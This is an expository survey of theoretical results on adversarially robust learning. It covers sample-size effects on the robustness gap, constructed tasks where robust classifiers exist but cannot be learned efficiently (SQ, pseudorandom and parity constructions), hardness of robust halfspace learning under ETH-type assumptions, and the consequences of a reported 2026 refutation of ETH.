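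### When more data widens a gap

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images than ordinary networks do. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that more training data can increase the difference in test loss on unperturbed data between a robustly trained model and an ordinarily trained one. This gap is not the difference between a single model's robust and ordinary error.

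They used a Gaussian model with linear classifiers, kept every weight within fixed limits, and took $-y\,w\cdot x$ as the loss. Under these rules, robust training gives a pixel full weight if its average over the sign-corrected training images is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, and no weight otherwise. Ordinary training always gives it full weight. Suppose that each pixel has a true mean of $\mu_0$ and noise of size $\sigma_0$:

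- If $\varepsilon>\mu_0$, more data makes it ever clearer that the pixels fall below the threshold. Robust training discards more of them while ordinary training makes better use of them, so the gap grows with every sample and never closes.
- If $\varepsilon<\mu_0$, the gap closes in the end, because robust training eventually keeps every pixel. But it grows first, at least as long as
$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\ 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma_0}{\mu_0}\Big)^2 .$$

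With the values from the earlier example ($\mu_0=1$, $\sigma_0=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$), the gap keeps growing until there are at least 37 samples. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu_0$, this growth phase becomes arbitrarily long. In the same group of results, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can help a robust model, hurt it, or first do one and then the other.

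These theorems do not show that more data makes a classifier easier to attack. They also rely on a loss that keeps falling as a classifier's scores grow on images it already gets right, so discarding a weak pixel raises the loss even when the remaining pixels would suffice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best robust network had lower ordinary accuracy than an ordinary network, but the gap shrank from about 11 points to about 7 when both used the 500,000 unlabelled images as well as the 50,000 labelled ones.

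## Tasks with a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, 2018–2019

More training data helps only if the learner can turn it into a robust classifier in a feasible time, and RERM does not guarantee this. Faster methods exist for some tasks. To show that they cannot exist for all, theorists constructed tasks, in three papers from 2018 and 2019, in which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and a modest number of examples determines a robust one, but no efficient algorithm can find it. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

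### Two classes hidden in a random subspace

The first task, by Bubeck and colleagues, starts from two distributions on the real line that are hard to tell from a Gaussian. A simple pair shows the idea:

- Distribution $A$ takes the values $-1$ and $1$, each with probability 1/2.
- Distribution $B$ takes the value $0$ with probability 2/3, and the values $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each.

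$A$ and $B$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of $x^3$ is 0 for both, as for a standard Gaussian. The average of $x^4$ is 1 for $A$ but 3 for both $B$ and the Gaussian. The three can't be told apart using only the averages of lower powers, even though the closest values of $A$ and $B$ are 0.73 apart.

These values are the zeros of the second and third Hermite polynomials, and later polynomials continue the pattern. With the right probabilities, the zeros of the $m$th polynomial match the first $2m-1$ moments of the Gaussian (the averages of its powers). Each zero is also at least a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ from every zero of the next polynomial. Bubeck and colleagues added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/m$ to the zeros of the $m$th and $(m+1)$th polynomials. For large $m$ the noise is much smaller than the gaps, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

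They then hid this pair in a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. Each of the $k$ coordinates within the subspace follows $A$ for inputs of the first class and $B$ for inputs of the second. The other $d-k$ coordinates are Gaussian noise in both classes. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify an input by projecting it onto the subspace and counting how many coordinates lie near a value of $A$ and how many near a value of $B$. Typical inputs from different classes differ by at least order $1/\sqrt m$ in most of the $k$ coordinates, so they are at least order $\sqrt{k/m}$ apart, and the classifier tolerates perturbations of that order.

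So far even ordinary classification is hard. Bubeck and colleagues made it easy by adding one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number $\rho$ for the second. A linear classifier can read the label from it, but an attacker whose radius exceeds $\rho$ can erase the difference. For any small constant $\gamma>0$, their theorem states that:

- a learner can find an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time;
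- about $d$ examples suffice to learn a classifier with robust error of at most 1% at a Euclidean radius of order $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$, if computing time does not matter;
- at any radius above $\rho$, a statistical query algorithm needs $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries to learn a classifier with robust error of at most 1%, even if every answer is accurate to within $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$.

Here $\Omega(1)$ stands for some positive constant and $\Omega(\gamma)$ for a positive multiple of $\gamma$, so the number of queries is exponential in a power of the dimension. The tolerated radius can be any constant, which in high dimension is small compared with the length of a typical input, about $\sqrt d$.

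### What the statistical query model covers

In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. A learner with real data could answer $T$ such queries from about $T/\tau^2$ examples. The theorem holds even when $\tau$ is exponentially small, so SQ learners fail even with more accurate averages than any polynomial number of examples could provide.

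The model covers most methods in common use, including logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It leaves out methods that depend on individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification and Gaussian elimination.

To prove the lower bound, Bubeck and colleagues considered an exponentially large collection of subspaces, any two of them nearly perpendicular. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the densities of the same class for two different hidden subspaces, and let $P$ be the Gaussian density. The quantity

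$$\int \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P(x)}\,dx-1$$

measures how far the two deviate from the Gaussian in the same way. Because the moments match, it is at most $m^{O(k)}d^{-\Omega(m)}$, which is tiny when $m$ is large enough compared with $k$. If a single query had a clearly non-Gaussian answer for many subspaces at once, the corresponding distributions would have to deviate in similar ways, and they do not. Each query can therefore expose only a minute share of the subspaces. For all the others, the answer that a plain Gaussian would give is correct to within the allowed error, and it reveals nothing about either class.

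### Whether lattice algorithms break the first task

Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task is hard for every kind of algorithm but could not prove it. They argued that, in nearest-neighbour classification, the distances from a new input to the examples of each class follow almost the same distribution, which suggests that the method would need exponentially many examples. At the time, the only known problems with exponential statistical-query (SQ) lower bounds and polynomial-time solutions involved linear equations over finite fields. They wrote that an efficient algorithm for their real-valued task would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

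In 2021 two groups found efficient algorithms for very similar problems. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, and Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, studied data that are Gaussian in every direction except one hidden direction $v$. The simplest case is the one where $v\cdot x$ is always a whole number. Any $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation $\sum_i c_i x_i=0$, whose coefficients the learner can compute. Taking the product with $v$ gives

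$$\sum_i c_i\,(v\cdot x_i)=0,$$

so the unknown whole numbers $n_i=v\cdot x_i$ satisfy an equation with known coefficients. Hardly any other small whole numbers do. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice, recovers them in polynomial time, and the linear equations $v\cdot x_i=n_i$ then give $v$.

The method does not work on the task of Bubeck and colleagues, because it tolerates almost no noise. LLL finds a solution that may be exponentially longer than the shortest one, so the true solution must fit the equation extremely well to be distinguishable from others. Diakonikolas and Kane require the values to be exact to within about $2^{-d}$ or less, which for an input of CIFAR-10's size is below $10^{-900}$. In the robust learning task the blur is $1/m$, where $m$, the number of matched moments, is a small power of $d$. Even if $m$ were 1,000,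 the blur would be 0.001. The task also hides $k$ directions instead of one.

The lower bound also depends on the noise, because the general SQ bound from which this line of work started does not cover exact, discrete values, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out. The noise that makes the proof work therefore also blocks the attack. Zadik and colleagues note that their algorithm does not contradict the known SQ lower bounds. They add that one of the problems they solve becomes provably hard with noise of order one over a polynomial, if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. That problem has evenly spaced values instead of Hermite zeros, so it is closely related to the robust learning task but not identical to it.

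Still, an SQ lower bound is weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2018. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) extended the bound to discrete hidden distributions, including cases that LLL solves efficiently. A problem that tolerates noise is not necessarily hard either. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) studied a different detection problem, on which every low-degree polynomial of the data fails. Such failure is a common sign of hardness, yet a simple algorithm solves the problem despite noise. They conjecture that efficient SQ algorithms cannot solve it. Their algorithm looks for a few points that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. In the task of Bubeck and colleagues, each class spreads over slabs of dimension $d-k$, nearly the full space, so a few points would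 not reveal the hidden structure.

### A label bit followed by a pseudorandom string

Later in 2018, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced the SQ model with a cryptographic assumption and aimed for a much larger radius. They used a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits.

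Suppose one class consists of 1,000-bit strings that a generator produces from 500-bit seeds, and the other consists of strings of 1,000 coin tosses. Only $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings are outputs of the generator. A classifier can label a string as generated if it lies within 50 flipped bits of some output. If an attacker flips 50 bits of a random string, this rule mislabels the result only if the original string was within 100 flips of an output, which is true of fewer than one random string in two billion. The rule is therefore robust to any 50 flips, but applying it could mean searching through $2^{500}$ seeds, which is too slow to run.

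To obtain a fast classifier, the paper used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes the output easy to recognise. In the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, the key is a pair of large primes $p$ and $q$ that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and all arithmetic is modulo their product $N=pq$. The generator starts from a square modulo $N$, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one.

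With $p=7$ and $q=11$, all calculations are modulo 77. Starting from 9, the successive roots are 25, 16 and 4 (25 squared is 625, which leaves 9 when divided by 77). The first root is odd and the other two are even, so the output is 100. Writing the starting number in seven bits gives the string 0001001 100. The task puts one more bit in front to give away the label: 0 if the rest is generated, 1 if it is random. Two examples might be:

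| Class | Original input | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0 0001001 100 | 0 0001001 100 |
| Random | 1 0110100 101 | 0 0110100 101 |

As in the earlier toy task, an ordinary classifier needs only the first bit. The attacker sets this bit to 0 in every input, which changes at most one bit, and the learner must then tell the remaining strings apart. Someone who knows the primes can do this. In the first string, 9 is a square modulo both 7 and 11, and its roots reproduce the digits 100. The second string starts with 52, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and no square leaves that remainder. Anyone can factor 77, but no known method can feasibly recover the primes of an $N$ with many hundreds of digits. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which holds that squares modulo $N$ are hard to recognise without the primes, no efficient learner does noticeably better than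 chance. Yet the number of examples needed to determine the key is only proportional to the key's length.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that their task has an efficient classifier that withstands perturbations comparable in size to the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Because the outputs are sparse, there is a classifier that withstands many flipped bits, but it is slow. Using the primes makes classification fast, but this works only on strings that the attacker has left intact. In the example, flipping a single bit changes the starting number from 9 to 1, whose roots are all 1. The key holder then expects the digits 111 and mistakes a generated string for a random one.

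The key holder can undo a few flips by trying every possibility. In a 1,000-bit string there are 1,000 ways to flip one bit, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to flip ten. This search is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the strings get longer. It is unknown whether the primes allow a better method. Degwekar and colleagues relate this question to a long-standing open problem in computational number theory: whether the primes still help if the attacker deletes the one number that the generator reveals in full.

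### Error-correcting codes as a repair

Degwekar and colleagues solved the problem with error-correcting codes. Such a code turns a message into a longer string, and an efficient decoder can recover the message even if someone has altered part of the string. They used a code that turns $n$ bits into $m$ bits, with $m$ proportional to $n$, and allows the message to be recovered after any $m/8$ bit flips.

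The second ingredient is a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which assigns a bit to every string $x$. To anyone without the key $k$, these bits look like independent coin tosses. For a random $x$, an input of the first class is

$$\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\big),$$

and an input of the second class is

$$\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

This task adds an error-correcting code to the cipher version of the toy task. The code lets a classifier given $k$ succeed even if the attacker flips any $m/8$ bits. The classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, and checks whether the last bit of the decoded message equals $F_k(x)$.

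A learner without the key fails when the attacker sets the first bit to 0, because it must then predict $F_k$ at a value of $x$ that was not in its training data. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography requires them, and any one-way function can be used to build pseudorandom functions. With better codes, a classifier could tolerate almost $m/4$ flips, or almost $m/2$ with a longer output from $F_k$.

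Even after the repair, every task so far gives the label in a single fragile coordinate, attached to data that no efficient learner could otherwise classify. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that their task is hard because of the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations. With an image, by contrast, a network could ignore one pixel and still recognise a truck from the rest.

### A version without a label bit

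Another task by Degwekar and colleagues avoids this objection. The inputs are strings of $8n$ bits. Every string in the first class satisfies a fixed set of parity checks, each requiring a certain subset of the bits to contain an even number of ones. The second class consists of such strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can recover all the checks by Gaussian elimination, then classify new strings and even generate them.

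The attacker flips a few randomly chosen bits. Gaussian elimination then fails, because one wrong bit can make many equations wrong. Finding the class becomes an instance of learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations over bits when some of the equations are wrong. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard.

Whoever sets the task can build in a secret set of $n$ checks that each involve only about $\sqrt n/3$ bits. With $n=3{,}600$, which is too small to be secure but illustrates the arithmetic, the strings have 28,800 bits and each secret check involves 19 of them. An unaltered string passes every secret check if it belongs to the first class and, because 19 is odd, fails every one if it belongs to the second. With high probability no bit occurs in more than 19 secret checks, so an attacker who flips 60 bits can change at most 1,140 of the 3,600 results, and a classifier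 that goes by the majority is still correct. In general this classifier tolerates about $\sqrt n$ flips, whereas a slow one could tolerate flips in about a tenth of all the bits.

Degwekar and colleagues consider this the more natural of their tasks, though they admit this is subjective. One reason to doubt it is that the ordinary classifier is easy to find only by Gaussian elimination, which lies outside the SQ model. Learning parities is a standard example of a problem that SQ algorithms cannot solve even without noise. Gradient descent finds accurate image classifiers, but it would probably fail on this task even without perturbations.

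### Robust classifiers that are too slow to run

The same methods produce tasks in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient classifier is robust, however long it is trained. Degwekar and colleagues replaced $F_k$ with a function $g$ that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. A random function has this property, so the result requires no cryptographic assumption. After the attacker erases the label bit, a slow classifier can still decode the string and compute $g(x)$, but an efficient one cannot do better than chance.

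A drawback is that nobody can generate the examples efficiently either, since that also requires computing $g$. A second version avoids this by using a one-way permutation $f$, which is a one-way function that maps $n$-bit strings one-to-one onto $n$-bit strings, and a hard-core bit $b(x)$, which is easy to compute from $x$ but infeasible to guess from $f(x)$. Each example encodes $f(x)$ together with $b(x)$ or its opposite. The generator can produce examples easily because it picks $x$ first, but the classifier sees $f(x)$ and not $x$, so it would have to guess $b(x)$ from $f(x)$. The parity task also becomes one of this kind if the attacker may flip a constant fraction of the bits, assuming that even unlimited advance study of the parity checks does not help an efficient algorithm cope with that much noise.

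### What hardness on images would imply

None of these tasks uses data that resembles photographs. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their thesis was whether a hardness result could be proved for natural distributions. They considered this difficult because there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images looks like. Degwekar and colleagues approached the question by proving a converse.

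Suppose a task has a classifier that is right on at least 90% of the inputs of each class under any allowed perturbation, and an efficient attack that holds every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Then one-way functions exist. The proof uses a procedure that chooses a bit, draws an example from the class with that label, applies the attack and publishes the result. The robust classifier can usually recover the bit from the published input, so the input almost determines the bit. But no efficient algorithm can recover it reliably, because such an algorithm would itself be a good classifier for the attacked inputs. The procedure is therefore easy to carry out and hard to reverse, and an older theorem turns any such procedure into a one-way function. The exact percentages matter little as long as the gap between them is large enough.

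If the learner can generate new examples of each class, the construction comes close to public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit by generating an example of the class that stands for it and attacking that example, and the receiver decrypts the result with the robust classifier. But the receiver would need to get the robust classifier along with the task, which is not possible when the task comes from nature.

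Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, since either researchers can learn robust classifiers efficiently or they gain new cryptographic tools. They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs yielded one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They tentatively take the optimistic view that an efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". This view supports the last explanation on the 2018 list over the computational one that Bubeck and colleagues favoured.

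The inference depends on a demanding definition of hardness, in which one efficient attack must work against all efficiently learned classifiers. Typical attacks on image networks, such as projected gradient descent, construct a separate perturbation for each network. Degwekar and colleagues considered a weaker definition, in which the attacker may query the classifier before choosing the perturbation. Under this definition, for every time limit $T$, a single attack defeats all classifiers that run within $T$, but the attack may take longer than $T$. They could not derive a one-way function from this. Robust image classification could therefore be infeasible to learn in the weaker sense without any cryptographic consequence, and the optimistic reading would not apply.

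*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) comes closer to practice. It proved that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a watermark that marks a model as its owner's, a defence against adversarial examples, or a transferable attack, meaning a set of inputs that defeats every opponent with equal resources. Such an attack is much stronger than the familiar transfer of perturbations between image networks, and it again implies a cryptographic primitive.

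Computational limits can also hinder the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) took an arbitrary task with a vulnerable classifier and attached a short digital signature to each input. Their classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Misleading perturbations still exist, but finding one requires forging a signature, which an efficient attacker cannot do. The usual definition of robust error would count these perturbed inputs as failures even though no efficient attacker could find them. The paper left open whether a similar approach could work for image classification, where inputs carry no signatures and attackers easily find adversarial examples for ordinary networks.

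### The search for a natural hard task since 2019

Later work does not appear to have found this kind of hardness in a natural task. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) also used a constructed task, to study whether efficient robust learning needs more parameters. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) called the parity task "cryptography-inspired" and proved a complexity bound for robustly training general networks of a common type. That bound is worst-case, so it need not apply to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes the same limit in a related theorem about networks of threshold units, whose hard distribution comes from an encryption scheme rather than from images or language.

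For at least one well-behaved kind of data, robustness turns out to add little to the computational cost. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, assumed that the inputs are Gaussian and compared their learner with the best classifier whose boundary is not too extensive, meaning that at most a share $Kr$ of the inputs lies within a distance $r$ of it, for every $r$. Their algorithm returns a classifier whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best one and whose own boundary has only $O(Kr)$ of the inputs within the chosen distance $r$. When $Kr$ is at most of order $\epsilon$, it runs in time

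$$d^{\tilde O(K^2/\epsilon^2)},$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Up to such factors in the exponent, this matches the SQ lower bound for the same problem without any robustness requirement.

Earlier algorithms for this setting fit a polynomial to the labels and return its sign, which can be accurate and still fragile. A natural remedy is to penalize the polynomial for varying within distance $r$ of each input, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra variable and impose, approximately, the condition

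$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|\le \partial_a Q(x,a).$$

Under this condition, raising $a$ by some amount increases $Q$ at least as much as moving $x$ by the same distance can decrease it. So $Q(x+z,0)$ lies between $Q(x,-r)$ and $Q(x,r)$ for every perturbation $z$ of length up to $r$. The difference between these two bounds is easy to compute, and an attacker who moves $x$ by at most $r$ cannot change $Q(x,0)$ by more than this difference.

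The result does not contradict the earlier constructions, because their inputs are not Gaussian. It also does not provide a practical method for images, since with $K=1$ and a permitted excess error of 10%, the exponent is of order 100, and $3{,}072^{100}$ is about $10^{349}$. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for modern large-scale systems "remains far from reach".

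## Hardness results for simple classifiers and the assumptions beneath them, 2019–2026

The constructed tasks do not show whether robust learning is hard for classifiers in everyday use. The simplest of these is the linear classifier, or halfspace. If some halfspace labels all the data correctly even under attack, polynomial-time algorithms can find one, for both Euclidean and per-pixel perturbations. They can also handle labels flipped purely at random. Learning becomes difficult under arbitrary noise, where even the best halfspace misclassifies some examples and the learner does not know which errors to accept.

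### Learning a halfspace from noisy data

As in the Gaussian model, an attacker with radius $\gamma$ can lower the score $y\,w\cdot x$ by at most $\gamma\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the sum of the absolute weights for a per-pixel attacker and the Euclidean length of $w$ for a Euclidean one. If $w$ is scaled so that $\|w\|=1$, the halfspace withstands the attack on any example whose score exceeds $\gamma$, so robust learning means finding a $w$ that gives as many examples as possible a score, or margin, above $\gamma$. The data must also have a fixed scale, with points of length at most 1 in the Euclidean case and pixel values between $-1$ and $1$ in the per-pixel case.

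Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius $\gamma$. Matching it exactly is intractable, so Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, asked for a halfspace $h$ that is slightly worse in both radius and error:

$$R_{(1-\nu)\gamma}(h)\ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\epsilon .$$

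Their algorithm relies on an online learner, which sees one example at a time and corrects itself after each mistake. If some halfspace has margin $\gamma$ on every example, such a learner makes at most $M$ mistakes, however many examples it sees. The algorithm starts with an empty collection of examples and repeats these steps up to $M+1$ times:

1. Run the online learner on the collection to get a halfspace.
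2. List the training examples that this halfspace gets wrong at the slightly smaller radius. If there are none, return the halfspace.
3. Otherwise toss a coin. Either return the halfspace anyway, or add a random example from the list to the collection.

A run can fail by adding a bad example, one that the best halfspace also gets wrong. But while the current error is above $(1+\delta)\,\mathrm{OPT}$, the list is at least $1+\delta$ times as long as the set of bad examples, so a random pick from it is good with probability at least $\delta/2$. With probability at least $(\delta/4)^{M+1}$, a run picks only good examples and never stops too early. Such a run must end with a good halfspace, because otherwise the online learner would have made more than $M$ mistakes on good examples. About $(4/\delta)^{M+1}$ runs therefore make success likely.

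The running time is therefore exponential in $M$. For Euclidean perturbations, $M$ is of order $1/\gamma^2$, and with $\nu$ and $\delta$ fixed the algorithm takes time $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. For per-pixel perturbations, $M$ is of order $(\log d)/\gamma^2$, which raises the time to $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$. When CIFAR-10 pixels run from $-1$ to $1$, the usual radius is $16/255$ and $1/\gamma^2$ is 254. Ignoring the constants in the exponents, that is about $10^{76}$ steps for Euclidean perturbations of the same relative size and $10^{886}$ for per-pixel ones. The obstacle here is computation rather than data, because the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$ or $(\log d)/\gamma^2$.

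### Why per-pixel perturbations are harder

A halfspace can withstand per-pixel attacks while relying on only a few pixels. If $w$ puts weight $1/k$ on each of $k$ pixels, and those pixels are randomly $-1$ or $1$, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt k$ in size, so a margin of $\gamma$ allows about $1/\gamma^2$ pixels. There are roughly $d^{1/\gamma^2}$ ways to choose them from $d$ pixels.

Euclidean robustness rules out most such candidates, since a large change to a few pixels is small in Euclidean length. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives an earlier algorithm that uses this directly. A halfspace with Euclidean margin $\gamma$ on most points must have a sizeable component within the roughly $1/\gamma^2$ directions in which the data are largest. The algorithm guesses that component, then repeats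 the process on the points it still misclassifies. The number of guesses does not depend on $d$.

The 2020 paper used a conjecture about 3-SAT to show that the computation needed in the per-pixel case is unavoidable. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each with up to three ways to satisfy it. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Under Gap-ETH, exponential time is necessary even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses.

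The proof starts from a labelling problem in which each of $k$ items needs one of many labels, and the labels must satisfy given rules. Exhaustive search takes time $n^{O(k)}$, where $n$ is the size of the instance. Gap-ETH implies that no algorithm is much faster, even for distinguishing instances whose rules can all be satisfied from instances that are far from satisfiable. The reduction has one coordinate for each item-label pair, so a labelling becomes a halfspace with weight $1/k$ on the $k$ coordinates for its chosen pairs. Each training example checks many rules at once, with random signs.

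Suppose there are 100 items and each rule involves four of them. If the labels agree, the weights add up in fours, and 25 randomly signed terms of 0.04 give a typical score of 0.2. If they all disagree, 100 separate terms of 0.01 give only 0.1. A learner that finds the larger margin therefore solves the labelling problem. Since $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt k$, no proper learner can guarantee 1.5 times $\mathrm{OPT}$ in time

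$$f(1/\gamma)\; d^{\,o(1/\gamma^2)}\;\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)$$

for any function $f$, if Gap-ETH holds and $\nu$ is a small enough constant. This matches the algorithm up to the constant in the exponent.

The 2019 paper gives three lower bounds for the Euclidean case, each from a different assumption:

- If the randomized version of ETH holds, any proper learner that guarantees a constant multiple of $\mathrm{OPT}$ needs time $2^{(1/\gamma)^{2-o(1)}}$.
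- If NP differs from RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error, no such learner runs in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\gamma$.
- If FPT differs from W[1], no proper learner can match $\mathrm{OPT}$ itself, up to $\epsilon$, in time $f(1/\gamma)$ multiplied by a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. This assumption says that finding $k$ mutually connected vertices in a graph, a $k$-clique, takes more than $f(k)$ multiplied by a fixed polynomial.

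The proof of the last bound represents a choice of $k$ vertices by giving each one a weight of $1/\sqrt k$ in the halfspace. For every pair of vertices not joined by an edge, one training example is used to check whether both were chosen. The halfspace's score on that example is twice as large when both are chosen as when only one is, so a threshold between the two values leaves a margin of order $1/\sqrt k$.

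### The restriction to proper learners

All of these bounds concern proper learners, which must output a halfspace. This restriction alone can make learning hard. Unless RP equals NP, no efficient learner can properly learn halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1, even from noiseless data, but the task becomes easy if the learner may use other weights. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, use this example to explain why hardness results for proper learners can be misleading.

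For noisy halfspaces with a Euclidean margin, improper algorithms run in time $2^{\tilde O(1/\gamma)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At $\gamma=0.1$, ignoring those factors and constants, this reduces $2^{100}$ to $2^{10}$. However, these algorithms use a number of examples that is exponential in $1/\gamma$. They also bound only their ordinary error, relative to the best halfspace's robust error, so they don't settle how quickly an improper learner can become robust. People who train neural networks have no reason to require a halfspace, so we can infer little from the lower bounds about what such networks can learn.

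### Finding a perturbation and learning a robust network

A different hardness result concerns the attacker. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks, whose units compute $\max(0,t)$, is NP-complete. A short construction shows why finding perturbations is hard. Take a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses and let each of $n$ pixels stand for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For a clause such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", let $t_c=x_1+(1-x_2)+x_3$. A small ReLU network can compute

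$$s(x)=\sum_{c}\min(1,\,t_c)\;-\;m\sum_{i}\min(x_i,\,1-x_i).$$

The first sum counts satisfied clauses, and the second penalizes grey pixels so heavily that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 never lowers the score. The network outputs "cat" if $s(x)$ exceeds $m-\tfrac12$ and "dog" otherwise. It outputs "dog" for an image with every pixel at $\tfrac12$. Some change of at most $\tfrac12$ per pixel switches that output to "cat" if and only if the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that always found the smallest adversarial perturbation could therefore solve 3-SAT.

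This result concerns a fixed network designed to be hard to analyse, whereas a learner can choose one that is easy to check. But learning can be hard even when checking is easy. The smallest perturbation that changes a halfspace's answer has size $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, yet learning a robust halfspace from noisy data is hard for a proper learner. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* shows that training a ReLU network to be robust is harder still in the worst case, even for a single example, because it involves finding weights that work against every perturbation, a problem that lies outside NP under standard assumptions.

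### Hardness for every kind of learner

For decades, hardness results for improper learners relied on cryptographic assumptions or on the hardness of typical random instances. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave a reason in 2008 when they showed that proving such results from NP-hardness by certain standard reductions would have implausible consequences for complexity theory. Blanc and colleagues avoided this obstacle by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time.

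In their main construction, the unknown function is defined by a single satisfiable formula $\phi$. Given $\phi$ and a position $i$, it returns the $i$th bit of an error-correcting encoding of the formula's first satisfying assignment. It returns 0 on inputs with any other formula. A learner with unlimited time can get $\phi$ from one useful example and then work out the assignment. A fast learner can instead read most of the codeword from about $n$ examples.

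Suppose a fast learner needed only $s$ examples. One could then solve a formula by picking $s$ random positions, trying all $2^s$ strings of answers, running the learner on each and decoding the results. One of the strings is right, and checking an assignment is easy. If $s$ is of order $\log n$, there are only polynomially many strings, so this procedure would solve 3-SAT efficiently. Hence, if RP differs from NP, learning from so few examples takes more than polynomial time. Under the randomized version of ETH, the learner needs exponential time even with $\delta n$ examples, for some constant $\delta>0$.

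The task involves no attacker, so it applies to robust learning only in the trivial sense that a robust learner must also handle a radius of zero. It therefore does not explain why robust accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy. But it complicates the 2018 list of explanations, which treats lack of data and lack of computing power as alternatives. In this task, a constant number of examples determines the answer, and additional examples only reduce computing time.

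### What the refutation of ETH changes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that refute ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both, for any fixed clause length, as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

A simpler refutation followed within a month, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Gap-ETH is also refuted, because an algorithm for 3-SAT also distinguishes satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. The saving in the exponent is tiny at realistic sizes. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, the exponent is 97% of $n$ for a million variables and drops to a tenth of $n$ only beyond $2^{20{,}000}$ variables.

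Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. Under SH, for every fixed $c>0$, no algorithm decides all formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-c}}$. They proved SH equivalent to the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables $n$ in place of $L$. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, and most reductions from 3-SAT still give lower bounds, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

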